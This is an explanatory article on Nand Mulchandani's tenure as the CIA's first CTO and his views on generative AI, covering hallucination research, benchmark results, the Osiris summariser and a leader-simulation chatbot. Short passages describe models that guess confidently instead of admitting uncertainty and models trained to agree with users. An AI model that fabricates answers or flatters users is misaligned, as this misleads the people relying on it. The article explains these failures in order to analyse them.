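# The CIA's first Chief Technology Officer, Nand Mulchandani, and his views on generative AI

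## Why did the CIA create a Chief Technology Officer, and what was the job?

Nand Mulchandani, an American software entrepreneur, was the first Chief Technology Officer (CTO) of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main US foreign intelligence service, from June 2022 to June 2025. ChatGPT came out five months into his term, and a rush followed into generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned in large amounts of data. The CIA had created the post before then, for reasons that had more to do with China than with chatbots. Outside the agency, Mulchandani is best known for saying that people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", a remark reported in Fortune (2024). Most of the CIA's AI work is secret, so outsiders know about his part in it mainly from interviews and official statements.

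### Burns's reviews

William Burns became CIA director in early 2021. At his confirmation hearing, he had promised an "intensified focus" on competition with China, according to CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology*. Soon after taking office, he started four reviews of the agency, on subjects including China, technology, staff and partnerships.

Cameras, facial recognition and mobile phones had made it very hard for a CIA officer to cross a foreign city unnoticed. People at the agency call this "ubiquitous technical surveillance", and David Cohen, Burns's deputy, described it in September 2021 as an "enormous challenge". The agency also needed new technology for its own work, but it had trouble meeting that need, partly because of its habits.

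Burns picked Dawn Meyerriecks, who had led the CIA's science and technology directorate from 2014 to 2021, to look into this, presumably as the technology part of the four reviews. In The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story, she said that the CIA had long believed it could do everything itself. It had to accept that commercial companies had already built some of what it needed, with security designed in, and she saw "no reason that the CIA couldn't adopt and adapt commercial technology". Meyerriecks was summarising her own review more than three years later, but she was criticising the agency as an insider who had run one of the directorates that built things in-house. The belief can't have been universal, because around the turn of the century the agency had helped to found In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture fund that backs start-ups with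 technology useful to spies.

Burns announced the results on 7 October 2021. The CIA (2021) listed a China Mission Center, a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, a fellowship for outside experts, faster hiring and a new position of Chief Technology Officer, which it mentioned in half a sentence without giving any duties.

The CIA's mission centers bring together staff from different specialities to work on one region or problem. The technology center's job was easy to confuse with the CTO's. In the interview *Expert Q&A*, Sheetal Patel, who set up and led the center, described its task as studying emerging technologies and their industries, working out which mattered to national security, and making sure that no rival caught the United States by surprise. The center mostly looked at other people's technology, while the CTO was to look at the CIA's own as well.

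Michael Morell, a former deputy director, approved of the changes and told CBS News that the agency had "a long way to go" on technology. According to The Record's *CIA announces first-ever chief technology officer*, Burns told senators in March 2022 that technology was "the main arena" for competition with China, and he cited the CTO post, then still vacant, as evidence that he meant it.

### From start-ups to the Pentagon

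The CIA (2022) announced Mulchandani's appointment on 29 April 2022. He grew up in Mountain View, California, the son of an engineer who came to Silicon Valley to work for the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. After a degree in computer science and mathematics at Cornell, he joined Sun Microsystems in 1991 and worked on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. He then worked at four start-ups that were later bought by bigger companies: Oblix by Oracle, Determina by VMware, OpenDNS by Cisco and ScaleXtreme by Citrix.

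He seems to have co-founded three of the four companies, though the CIA credited him with co-founding all four. He told the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, that he joined OpenDNS as chief executive, and the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, lists him as a co-founder of only the other three.

Mulchandani says he ended up in government more or less by accident. He went back to university, first at Stanford and then at the Harvard Kennedy School, to prepare to run for office, but he never ran. Then someone introduced him to Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general who was setting up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office for spreading AI across the US military. Shanahan needed a CTO. Mulchandani says the matter took 30 minutes, and that he had never been to the Pentagon before.

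Mulchandani worked at the JAIC from 2019 to 2022. Official biographies usually mention that he was its acting director, a post he held for four months. He took over from Shanahan on 1 June 2020, according to Defense Daily, and the permanent replacement arrived on 1 October, according to JAIC's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*. He had been out of the post for a year and a half when the CIA hired him.

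The CIA's offer was quick too. He met Burns at headquarters, and within about ten minutes Burns rang to offer him the post. He took the oath on 21 June 2022.

### What the job was

Mulchandani was to report directly to Burns and lead the agency's technology strategy, according to The Record. In Fast Company's *The CIA’s CTO and deputy director explain the future of spying*, a joint interview with Cohen in March 2023, Mulchandani said Burns and Cohen were happy with how the agency handled daily emergencies and wanted someone to make "two big pivots".

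One was what he called a "one CIA" approach. The agency analyses intelligence, runs covert operations and hunts for foreign spies, and each of these activities has its own technical needs. On the podcast he quoted a colleague's line that the range runs from lipstick to satellites. This led to a great many separate projects. He wanted to rationalise them and combine the small ones into platforms that the whole agency could use, and he gave AI as the example of a technology that needs this. AI is a reasonable example because it depends on large stores of data and expensive computing, and small teams that each assemble their own will mostly end up with poor systems.

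The CTO's other task was to forecast what fields such as biotechnology, AI, computing, satellites and fusion would look like in two years and in five. The CIA had long made such forecasts about global security, Mulchandani said, but doing it for technology was "a brand-new thing for us". Cohen explained that the agency wanted to know both which technologies it should use and which a rival could turn into weapons. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the CTO's brief was still much wider than generative AI. Cohen named the fields the agency was watching: wireless networks, microelectronics, biotechnology, advanced computing (quantum computing in particular), financial technology and advanced power. He did not name AI in that list, although both men brought it up elsewhere in the interview.

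In January 2025 the New York Times described Mulchandani's mandate differently, as making it easier for private companies to sell to the CIA, and didn't mention common platforms or five-year outlooks. The emphasis may have shifted, or this may have been the part of the work he could talk about.

He also wrote, or at least led the writing of, an overall technology strategy for the agency. The podcast's hosts, who are CIA employees, said that he had spent "the better part" of a year on it and that it was complete. The episode came out on 9 March 2023, and the CIA (2023) billed it as his first interview as CTO. It is unclear whether the agency has released any of the strategy's text. The two pivots, which he described that same month, are probably the best guide to its contents, but outsiders cannot check how closely the agency followed it.

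### Small and secret against large and cheap

Mulchandani said in 2023 that the two halves of the job conflict. Traditional spying, he told the podcast, is about "small scale, small signatures", meaning that an operation has a particular target and leaves as little trace as possible. Technology companies, by contrast, want "scale, scale, scale". Nearly all the successful tools and business methods of the past few decades come from such companies, so an agency that wants the tools has to adopt some of the thinking behind them.

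He left the mechanics mostly unexplained. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the cost per user falls as more people use it. More users also find more of the faults. Secrecy makes it harder to share software widely. The CIA practises compartmentalization, restricting information to people with the clearance and authority to see it. One team may therefore be unable to tell another that it has already solved a problem, and both build their own tool. Sharing tools also creates a risk in the field. If a hundred operations rely on the same device or program, an adversary who learns to recognise it in one operation can recognise it in all of them.

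A common platform for "one CIA" saves money and gives an AI system more to work with, but it also lets a single intruder or disloyal employee reach more information. This risk matters much more for covert operations than for analysts who read foreign newspapers. That may be part of why Cohen told Fast Company that he saw a "near-term opportunity" for AI in open-source intelligence, which is drawn from unclassified public or commercially available material.

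Mulchandani wanted to keep the tradecraft that the CIA had built up over 75 years and wrap it in something "more agile, more scaled". He called the combination a huge challenge and did not claim to have an answer, saying, "Let's see how we can pull this off."

The CIA gave Mulchandani space on the seventh floor, near its top leadership, that was divided into hundreds of small rooms full of safes and paper. He had nearly all of the walls removed to break the habit of working separately. His staff worked in the open, which is unusual at the CIA, and he invited people from other parts of the agency to hear speakers there. He admitted that the arrangement "freaks some people out". The effort was fairly modest, since only so many people can pass through one office. In 2025, The New York Times still considered it an open question whether the new culture would last.

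### Who ran AI at the CIA?

Mulchandani did not run AI at the CIA, or at least not alone. Most of the relevant staff and systems belonged to the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which the agency set up in 2015. The directorate brought together information technology, data, AI, cyber operations, cyber defence and open-source intelligence, according to CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024). The same article lists the directorate's senior digital officers as the chief information officer, the chief data officer and the chief information security officer, but not the CTO. The list may be incomplete, but together with the report that he answered directly to Burns, it suggests that he worked outside the directorate and had to rely more on persuasion and strategy than on command.

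Jennifer Ewbank led the directorate from 2019 to early 2024, and her duties included data strategy and AI, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Jennifer Ewbank*. Her successor was Juliane Gallina, a former IBM vice-president who had been the agency's chief information officer. The CIA (2024) announced Gallina's appointment on 7 February 2024.

Lakshmi Raman joined the CIA as a software developer in 2002 and rose to become its chief AI officer and head of its Office of Artificial Intelligence. A conference programme from AFCEA DC, a professional association, places that office inside the directorate. Raman oversaw the CIA's AI strategy, which she explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. The strategy originally had three parts: understanding what adversaries can do with AI, using AI to improve the agency's internal operations, and responsible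 use, with standards and testing. A fourth part, on direct support for spying and analysis, was added later. She argued that without a chief AI officer, an organisation's AI work tends to become fragmented and duplicated, which is very close to Mulchandani's argument for "one CIA".

The overlap makes credit hard to assign. *Lakshmi Raman*, Billy Mitchell's short profile for the trade publication FedScoop, credits her with guardrails for AI and a common platform for shared digital services. Mulchandani also said he had come to build common platforms. Fortune listed a ChatGPT-like application for open-source material among the projects that he "oversees", although both open-source intelligence and AI belonged to the directorate. "Oversees" is the reporter's word, and it could mean anything from running the project to monitoring it. The safest reading is that he set direction and spoke for the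 agency in public, while Ewbank, Gallina and Raman managed most of the people who did the work.

### Departure, and what became of the post

Mulchandani left on 21 June 2025, exactly three years after he was sworn in. He announced his departure in a LinkedIn post and in an email quoted in FedScoop's *Nand Mulchandani steps down as CTO of the CIA*. He said he would keep advising the CIA while he returned to the technology industry and spent time in academia. The Hoover Institution then made him a visiting fellow for 2025–26. He said that in the job he had tried to "fundamentally transform our business model through technology", and that people in his line of work can't say much about it.

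There seems to be no public record of a successor, or of a decision to abolish the post. John Ratcliffe, who replaced Burns as director in January 2025, had praised Burns's technology efforts and promised to expand them, so there was no obvious reason to expect the job to disappear. Yet in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) went through his technology changes one by one, including the conversion of the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a narrower Directorate of Mission Systems, and did not mention a CTO. The agency's public web page, CIA's *Technology at the Agency*, doesn't mention one either. The post may still exist, especially since the CIA keeps many of its officers' names secret, but the agency introduced its first CTO with a press release and a podcast and does not appear to have done the same for a second.

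## What did he mean by a "crazy, drunk friend", and does it still describe the technology?

Mulchandani seems to have first used his best-known phrase, "crazy drunk friend", in public at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington in September 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *Treat AI as your ‘crazy drunk friend,’ not like ‘peanut butter’* (2023), he told the audience that AI can come up with "something so far outside of your range" that it opens up new directions. He called this "the really interesting creative side of things", and the system that does it "the crazy drunk friend".

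In January 2024, Mulchandani spoke about AI with Martin Casado and Derrick Harris of the venture capital firm a16z in *Intelligence in the Age of AI with new CTO of the CIA* (2024). Part of the talk dealt with hallucination, in which a generative model produces fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported. That May, Frank Bajak of the Associated Press (AP) asked him to explain the phrase "crazy, drunk friend" for *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA explains why it’s…* (2024). Mulchandani said a system that hallucinates can behave like a drinking companion whose odd remark "pushes you outside your normal conceptual boundary".

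In another AP story three days later, which Fortune carried, the reporter described the models as capable of great insight but also "bias-prone fibbers". Both times Mulchandani explained the phrase "crazy, drunk friend", he talked mainly about why the friend is worth listening to, though he also wanted people to be careful with chatbots.

### The argument behind the phrase

His reasoning starts from how the systems work. He told Bajak that they are "probabilistic in nature" and "so they are not precise". Conventional software follows fixed if-then rules, but a probabilistic system draws its output from likelihoods, so the output can vary and be wrong. Breaking Defense's reporter added that a chatbot doesn't "know" any facts and only calculates which word or word fragment is most likely to come next. This explanation appears among Mulchandani's remarks but is the reporter's own.

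AI therefore suits some jobs much better than others. At Billington he called it "absolutely fantastic" for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and he thought many problems in intelligence analysis were of this kind. Where a job needs precision, he said, "we're going to be incredibly challenged". The distinction makes sense because if a system misreads 50 out of 10,000 news articles, the overall trend will probably still be visible, but an analyst who relies on one of those 50 will have the wrong information.

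In 2024 he drew a slightly different line between suitable and unsuitable uses. He said the systems were excellent for art, poetry and painting, but that he "wouldn't yet" use them for precise mathematics or designing an aeroplane or a skyscraper.

Mulchandani said that experts can suffer from "conceptual blindness", when something is so far outside their training that they are not really aware of it. A specialist in a country's missile programme, for instance, may never think to look at its grain imports. A strange suggestion from a machine can prompt the specialist to look, even if the suggestion is wrong.

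I think this is right, but the suggestions that help most with conceptual blindness lie outside the expert's field, where the expert is worst at telling a good idea from nonsense, so someone else may have to judge them.

Training can also work against the use Mulchandani valued most. Developers refine models using feedback from human raters, who prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in a review of the causes of hallucination. A model that has learned to agree with its user is less likely to push that user toward new ideas.

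Mulchandani told Bajak that the systems can be "biased and narrowly focused", a related weakness he called the "rabbit hole" problem. He didn't explain how a narrow system could also be a cure for narrowness. One possible explanation is that a model is trained on text about nearly every subject, but builds each answer on the words it has already produced, so an answer that starts in one direction tends to continue in it. If so, asking the same question in several new conversations may help more than having one long conversation.

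He therefore objected to treating AI like "peanut butter", something to spread evenly over every problem. At Billington, he said that AI-based and logic-based systems "offer very different benefits for different types of problems". A payroll system, for example, should follow rules rather than be creative.

### How a fluent sentence comes out false

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. To illustrate what "probabilistic" means with invented numbers, suppose someone asks an LLM when a little-known minister took office. The model gives the correct year a probability of 45%, one wrong year 35%, and all other years a combined 20%. If the software picks a year at random according to these probabilities, it will be wrong 55% of the time, even though the correct year is the most likely answer.

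Removing the randomness makes a model's answers consistent, but not necessarily correct. Setting the software to always choose the most likely year would fix this case, but if the 45% and the 35% were swapped, it would produce the same wrong year every time.

The sentence reads just as well with the wrong year in it. The comparison with a drunk friend understates the problem here, because people can usually tell when a friend is drunk.

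A longer text is also more likely to contain an error. If a report makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. With twenty claims, it falls to about 36%. Real mistakes are often linked, because one wrong assumption can spoil several claims at once. A flawless report is therefore somewhat more likely than these figures suggest, but a flawed one will tend to contain several mistakes.

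Whether such a model is useful depends on the job. It can help an analyst brainstorm even if only one of its twenty ideas is good, because discarding the other nineteen takes only a few minutes. But a report with one false claim among twenty may be worse than useless, because the false claim looks just like the others and a reader has to check all twenty to find it.

### Why models guess

Mulchandani attributed hallucination to the probabilistic nature of the systems. Later research mostly supports him, but adds a cause he doesn't seem to have mentioned, the way developers test their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, describes both causes. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

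The errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would normally make errors after this stage even if every sentence in the text were true. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur constantly, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen it often enough can't work it out.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture of true and false statements, half of each, and sort them by whether the model gives them a high or a low probability. Then, roughly,

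rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting.

If the sorting goes wrong 10% of the time, the model will produce errors at least about 20% of the time. The full formula subtracts two corrections from that figure. One is the ratio of valid answers to false ones, which is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero.

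The rule is simpler for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the whole distribution of language, not to producing one word at a time, which they point out human speakers do too. The popular explanation that chatbots make things up because they only predict the next word is therefore incomplete at best.

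Developers then train the model further and could in principle teach it to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, the model in the example above scores 0.45 points on average by giving its most likely year and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also discourage admitting uncertainty, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

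Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. The instructions could be to answer only if more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus nine for a wrong answer. The same guess, with a 45% chance of being right, would then score 0.45 − (0.55 × 9), or −4.5 points on average, so the model would do much better to abstain.

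OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the results suggest how much abstaining can help. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, answering 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answering 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, which is about a third as many errors as o4-mini made.

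Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid it on all possible inputs. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. The two positions are close, because a model that abstains whenever it is unsure can avoid false statements only by leaving questions unanswered. People who buy an AI system mostly want answers, so this limits how far abstaining can solve the problem for them.

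### Error rates in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that asks difficult factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and penalises wrong answers. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. About a year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out the questions that had become too easy.

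The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's failed responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers were false.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly and rarely guessed at the rest. That makes it less like a drunk friend than like a cautious colleague who often has no answer.

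Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and handles the questions it can't answer very differently. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions. Mulchandani's comparison fits the most accurate model of 2026 fairly well, because it still guessed most of the time when it didn't have the answer.

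These questions are deliberately hard, so the rates overstate how often people run into errors in everyday use. They also test recall, and a model may do better or worse at summarising documents supplied by an analyst.

### Mathematics, and what a checker changes

Of Mulchandani's remarks, the one about precise mathematics has become the least accurate, although his use of "yet" shows that he expected the technology to improve. He doesn't seem to have publicly revised the comparison since.

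In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. With only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher, they produced 13 million lines in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

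The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build (DAPLab, 2026). The platform maps which theorems depend on which, so agents can work on different parts at once.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a multi-year project to do the same job, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but the job required the precision that Mulchandani had thought the systems lacked.

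The proof was written by an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A model of about that strength gives wrong answers to about a quarter of a set of hard factual questions. It can still produce millions of lines of correct mathematics, mainly because the checker, Lean, rejects any proof with an invalid step and the agents can try again. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being correct and nobody had checked them, the proof would have contained about 30 mistakes on average, and a single one could have been enough to ruin it. With Lean checking, even if nine attempts in ten are invalid, they use computing time but don't harm the result.

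An exact checker can therefore make an unreliable generator dependable, provided that the generator sometimes succeeds. People still need to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, since a valid proof of a subtly different theorem wouldn't prove the intended one. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof has no unproved placeholders.

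The models have also become much better at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. But mathematicians still need the checker to rely on a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

Mulchandani distinguished creative work from precise work. By 2026, it makes more sense to judge a task by how easily and exactly someone can check the output. Mathematics, which he considered unsuited to AI, has turned out to be one of its best uses. His examples of an aeroplane and a skyscraper fall somewhere in between, because engineers can simulate a design and test its parts, but no simulation captures everything that can go wrong.

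Much intelligence analysis is hard to check. If a model writes that a foreign leader intends to invade a neighbour within a year, an analyst can check that the speeches it cites exist and contain the quoted words, and Mulchandani expected analysts to be able to explain their sources. But the conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate, because the leader may be bluffing or undecided. Even waiting a year may not settle the question, since a leader who doesn't invade may have intended to and then changed his mind.

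## How did he think intelligence analysts should use language models?

The CIA built Osiris, an LLM application, to summarise open-source material for analysts across the US intelligence agencies. Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run" in his interview with Bajak, which also appeared as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*. He said it was the only large-scale use of an LLM that the agency had "disclosed publicly" by May 2024, as its other LLM projects were secret.

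### Osiris

Osiris runs on unclassified data and produces annotated summaries, and analysts can then ask a chatbot follow-up questions. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that thousands of analysts in the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris. It relied on several models from commercial companies that Mulchandani would not name.

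The CIA had described the plan eight months earlier. Martin and Manson (2023), in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China*, reported for Bloomberg that users could see the original source of what they read. Randy Nixon, who ran the agency's Open Source Enterprise, told them that the chatbot's answers would be "also sourced". Policymakers would not have access, so a machine's summary would normally pass through an analyst before reaching anyone who might act on it. Ewbank (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, stressed that Osiris "does not produce analytic products", meaning the finished assessments that agencies send to policymakers.

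The CIA does not seem to have published figures on how often the summaries contain mistakes, or on whether analysts who use Osiris do better work. "Home run" is the opinion of an official whose job included promoting the agency's technology.

### From a newspaper to a judgement

An invented example shows what Osiris leaves for the analyst to do. A provincial newspaper abroad reports that a port will close to civilian ships for three weeks. Software translates the article and 200 others from the region, and Osiris condenses them into a page. The page includes a claim that three ports are closing, with notes citing the source articles.

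The analyst first opens those articles to confirm that they exist and support the sentence. She may find that the original word means "restrict" rather than "close". She also has to work out whether the three newspapers reported independently or copied one press release. Then she asks the chatbot if the same ports closed in earlier years, and she has to check its answer the same way. Finally, without the chatbot, she writes that the navy is probably preparing an exercise and explains how confident she is and why.

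The notes help her catch anything the model made up, but they help much less with what it left out. If the summary cites eight articles, she can read them all in half an hour. But an article it doesn't cite might report that the local hospital is sending its patients home, which would make an exercise look less likely. To find that article, she would have to search separately or read a sample of the uncited articles, which would use up some of the time Osiris saved.

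### His rules for analysts

Mulchandani put summarisation first among the CIA's uses of LLMs. He told Bajak that no analyst can read everything the agency collects in a day, and that summaries had been a "game-changer" for following sentiment and global trends. Analysts then "dig into specifics" themselves. This fits his view that AI is good at patterns but bad at precision.

A drunk friend would be an unreliable person to summarise the newspapers, and Mulchandani's rule on sources was meant to deal with this problem. He said that analysts must be able "with full certainty" to annotate and explain the data they cite and how they reach their conclusions, and that "our tradecraft has not changed". He must have meant certainty about where each piece of information came from, since intelligence analysts are almost never certain that their conclusions are true.

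He also insisted that the human analyst "has primacy". Somebody has to weigh how important a piece of information is and how far to trust the person who supplied it. "We don't have machines replicate any of that", he said. He wanted a "co-pilot model", in which AI assists a human analyst, who keeps the judgement and the responsibility. He expected it to help most with brainstorming and productivity.

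Even so, he did not advocate going slowly. Bajak asked him about a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group on AI and national security, which gave the intelligence agencies two years to get beyond pilot projects. Mulchandani replied that the CIA was "all in 100%" and had already beaten the initial timeline "by a big margin".

### Can a simulated president have sources?

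CIA analysts have long used secret and public information to write profiles of foreign leaders, to predict how they will behave. In January 2025 The Star reported that over the previous two years the agency had developed a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers. Mulchandani praised it as an app that the CIA could "rapidly deploy" in a "cheaper, faster fashion".

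He was praising the speed and the cost, which have little to do with whether the answers are good. The report doesn't name the underlying model, give any measure of accuracy, or indicate whether a simulated answer has ever influenced a decision.

The chatbot is hard to reconcile with his rule on sources. If Osiris reports that three ports are closing, an analyst can look it up. But if a simulated president is asked about new sanctions and threatens to cut off gas exports, the analyst can't check the answer, because the real president has never faced the question. The developers could attach the speeches the answer draws on, but these would only show that the president has talked about gas before, not that he would cut it off.

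Such a tool is also difficult to test. Its developers could ask it about a leader's past decisions, but the model's training data may include how they turned out. They could wait for new decisions, but a leader makes few big ones. Even if the chatbot got seven out of ten yes-or-no predictions right, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 17% of the time.

Analysts can probably use the simulated president within the rule if they never cite it. An analyst might rehearse an argument with it, hear a threat she hadn't considered, and then look for evidence of that threat in real documents. This is when the drunk friend is most useful. But the answer may stick in her mind even if she finds no evidence. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too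 much weight. Analysts seem likely to give even more weight to an answer in the president's own voice.

### Information that has to stay apart

When Bajak asked about the biggest challenges, Mulchandani named compartmentalization and the way the CIA had built its systems. He said there wasn't much cultural resistance inside the agency.

A model is more useful when it has access to more data. Suppose one team knows from an informant that a shipping company is a front for a weapons programme, and another has the company's invoices. A system that could read both files might find a weapons-related shipment, but compartmentalization exists partly to stop anyone from combining such files without permission.

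Engineers can give a model access to documents in two main ways. They can train the model on the documents, but some of the content then ends up in the model, and a user without the right clearance might extract it with a well-chosen question. Or they can keep the documents in a database and have the software fetch the relevant ones for each question, after checking what that user is allowed to see. The second way is much safer, but two analysts with different clearances can get different answers to the same question. If finding a shipment requires both an informant's report and a set of invoices, and no one is allowed to read both, the analysts will miss it.

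Data is kept separate partly for security, but in many cases, Mulchandani said, the reasons are legal. He gave no example, but the restrictions on what the CIA may do with information about Americans are an obvious one. The agency can't waive a law the way it can clear another officer to read a secret file. He mentioned "really interesting technologies" for combining data while keeping encryption and privacy controls in place, but didn't name any.

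Linda Weissgold, the CIA's deputy director for analysis until 2023, told Bajak about software that alerted analysts at home when something important happened. The details were classified, so the analysts had to come in to see them.

John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, raised a related problem. Personal information about Americans may be embedded in a trained model, and he said that no developer can delete one piece of it and robustly guarantee that it is gone. Keeping documents in a separate database solves this for the agency's own files, since the model can't retrieve a record once staff delete it. It doesn't remove personal information that a commercial model learned from the internet before the CIA bought access to it. Beieler gave this kind of worry as a reason not to deploy a model quickly and risk discovering some unforeseen effect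 two or three years later.

### Deception and the tired analyst

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, made a fuller case for caution in the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (2024). He argued that the questions worth an analyst's time are mostly about will and intent, and that the evidence on them is incomplete, contradictory and adversarial. He compared the work to doing a jigsaw puzzle while someone steals your pieces and slips in pieces from another puzzle.

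This problem is especially serious for Osiris, because public information is the easiest kind to plant. A hostile service that wants the ports in the earlier example to look harmless could place 50 articles about a fishing festival. A summary might well present the festival as the accepted explanation, and every citation would lead to a real article. Analysts can use Mulchandani's rule on sources to detect claims that a model made up, but not planted stories.

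Mulchandani would presumably reply that judging sources is the human's job. But Brown also argues that the human may stop checking carefully. He cites research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard, who found that recruiters using a high-quality AI application became careless over time, "falling asleep at the wheel". An analyst who has found 500 notes correct will probably not look hard at the next one. The co-pilot model depends on her checking carefully, and better software may make her less likely to do so. The CIA could put deliberate errors into some summaries to see who notices, much as airports show their screeners images of fake weapons, but there is no public sign that it does.

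Brown was also sceptical about predicting leaders. He wrote that analysts can sometimes estimate how groups will behave on average, but that individuals are famously difficult to predict. This objection applies to the leader chatbot, though he was writing ten months before the public heard of it.

Brown accepted that AI could take over much routine summarising if people checked the work. He wanted it to be "primarily an aid to human analysis", which is more or less Mulchandani's co-pilot model. But they disagreed about pace, and Brown called the drive to put generative AI into the most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best".

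### The black box and the miracle weapon

Weissgold doubted that any president would accept an intelligence agency saying that "the black box just told me so". In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which decision-makers have a service observe and interpret events for them because they can't be everywhere. A president who relies on such a service can't check the evidence first-hand, so he needs someone who can answer his questions about it.

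Mulchandani's sourcing rule is a good answer to her as long as the analyst's reasons are the analyst's own. It works less well when the model has found a pattern across 10,000 articles that no person has read. The analyst can then at least count something simple, such as how often "mobilisation" appears each week, and show the president the count.

Weissgold expected war-gaming to be the technology's "killer app", which makes sense because a simulated enemy can be useful even when it is wrong. The CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 69, No. 4 (Extracts, December 2025)* includes an article on lessons from Snow Globe, an AI system for multiplayer war games.

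William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, warned Bajak that careless adoption could lead to unlawful surveillance or more civilian deaths. The co-pilot model does almost nothing to prevent such abuse, because it is meant to make analysis accurate. If an agency shouldn't be watching someone, a perfectly sourced summary of his movements is still an abuse. Restricting Osiris to open-source material doesn't remove the risk either, because, as Martin and Manson point out, the open-source data that agencies buy can include records of where people have been.

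Hartung also doubted the promises. He said the military and intelligence agencies had presented earlier technologies as "miracle weapons" that fell short, including the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and the Star Wars missile defence programme of the 1980s.

The best public evidence against his view comes from outside the CIA. In 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power used AI, including generative AI, to study fentanyl trafficking from China in an operation that the Defense Intelligence Agency coordinated. The operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. That is a big difference, but "suspicious" is a broad category, and the figures don't show how many of the additional companies and people were traffickers. Rhombus also says it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty.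 One correct forecast is very little evidence that its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time.

### From co-pilot to coworker

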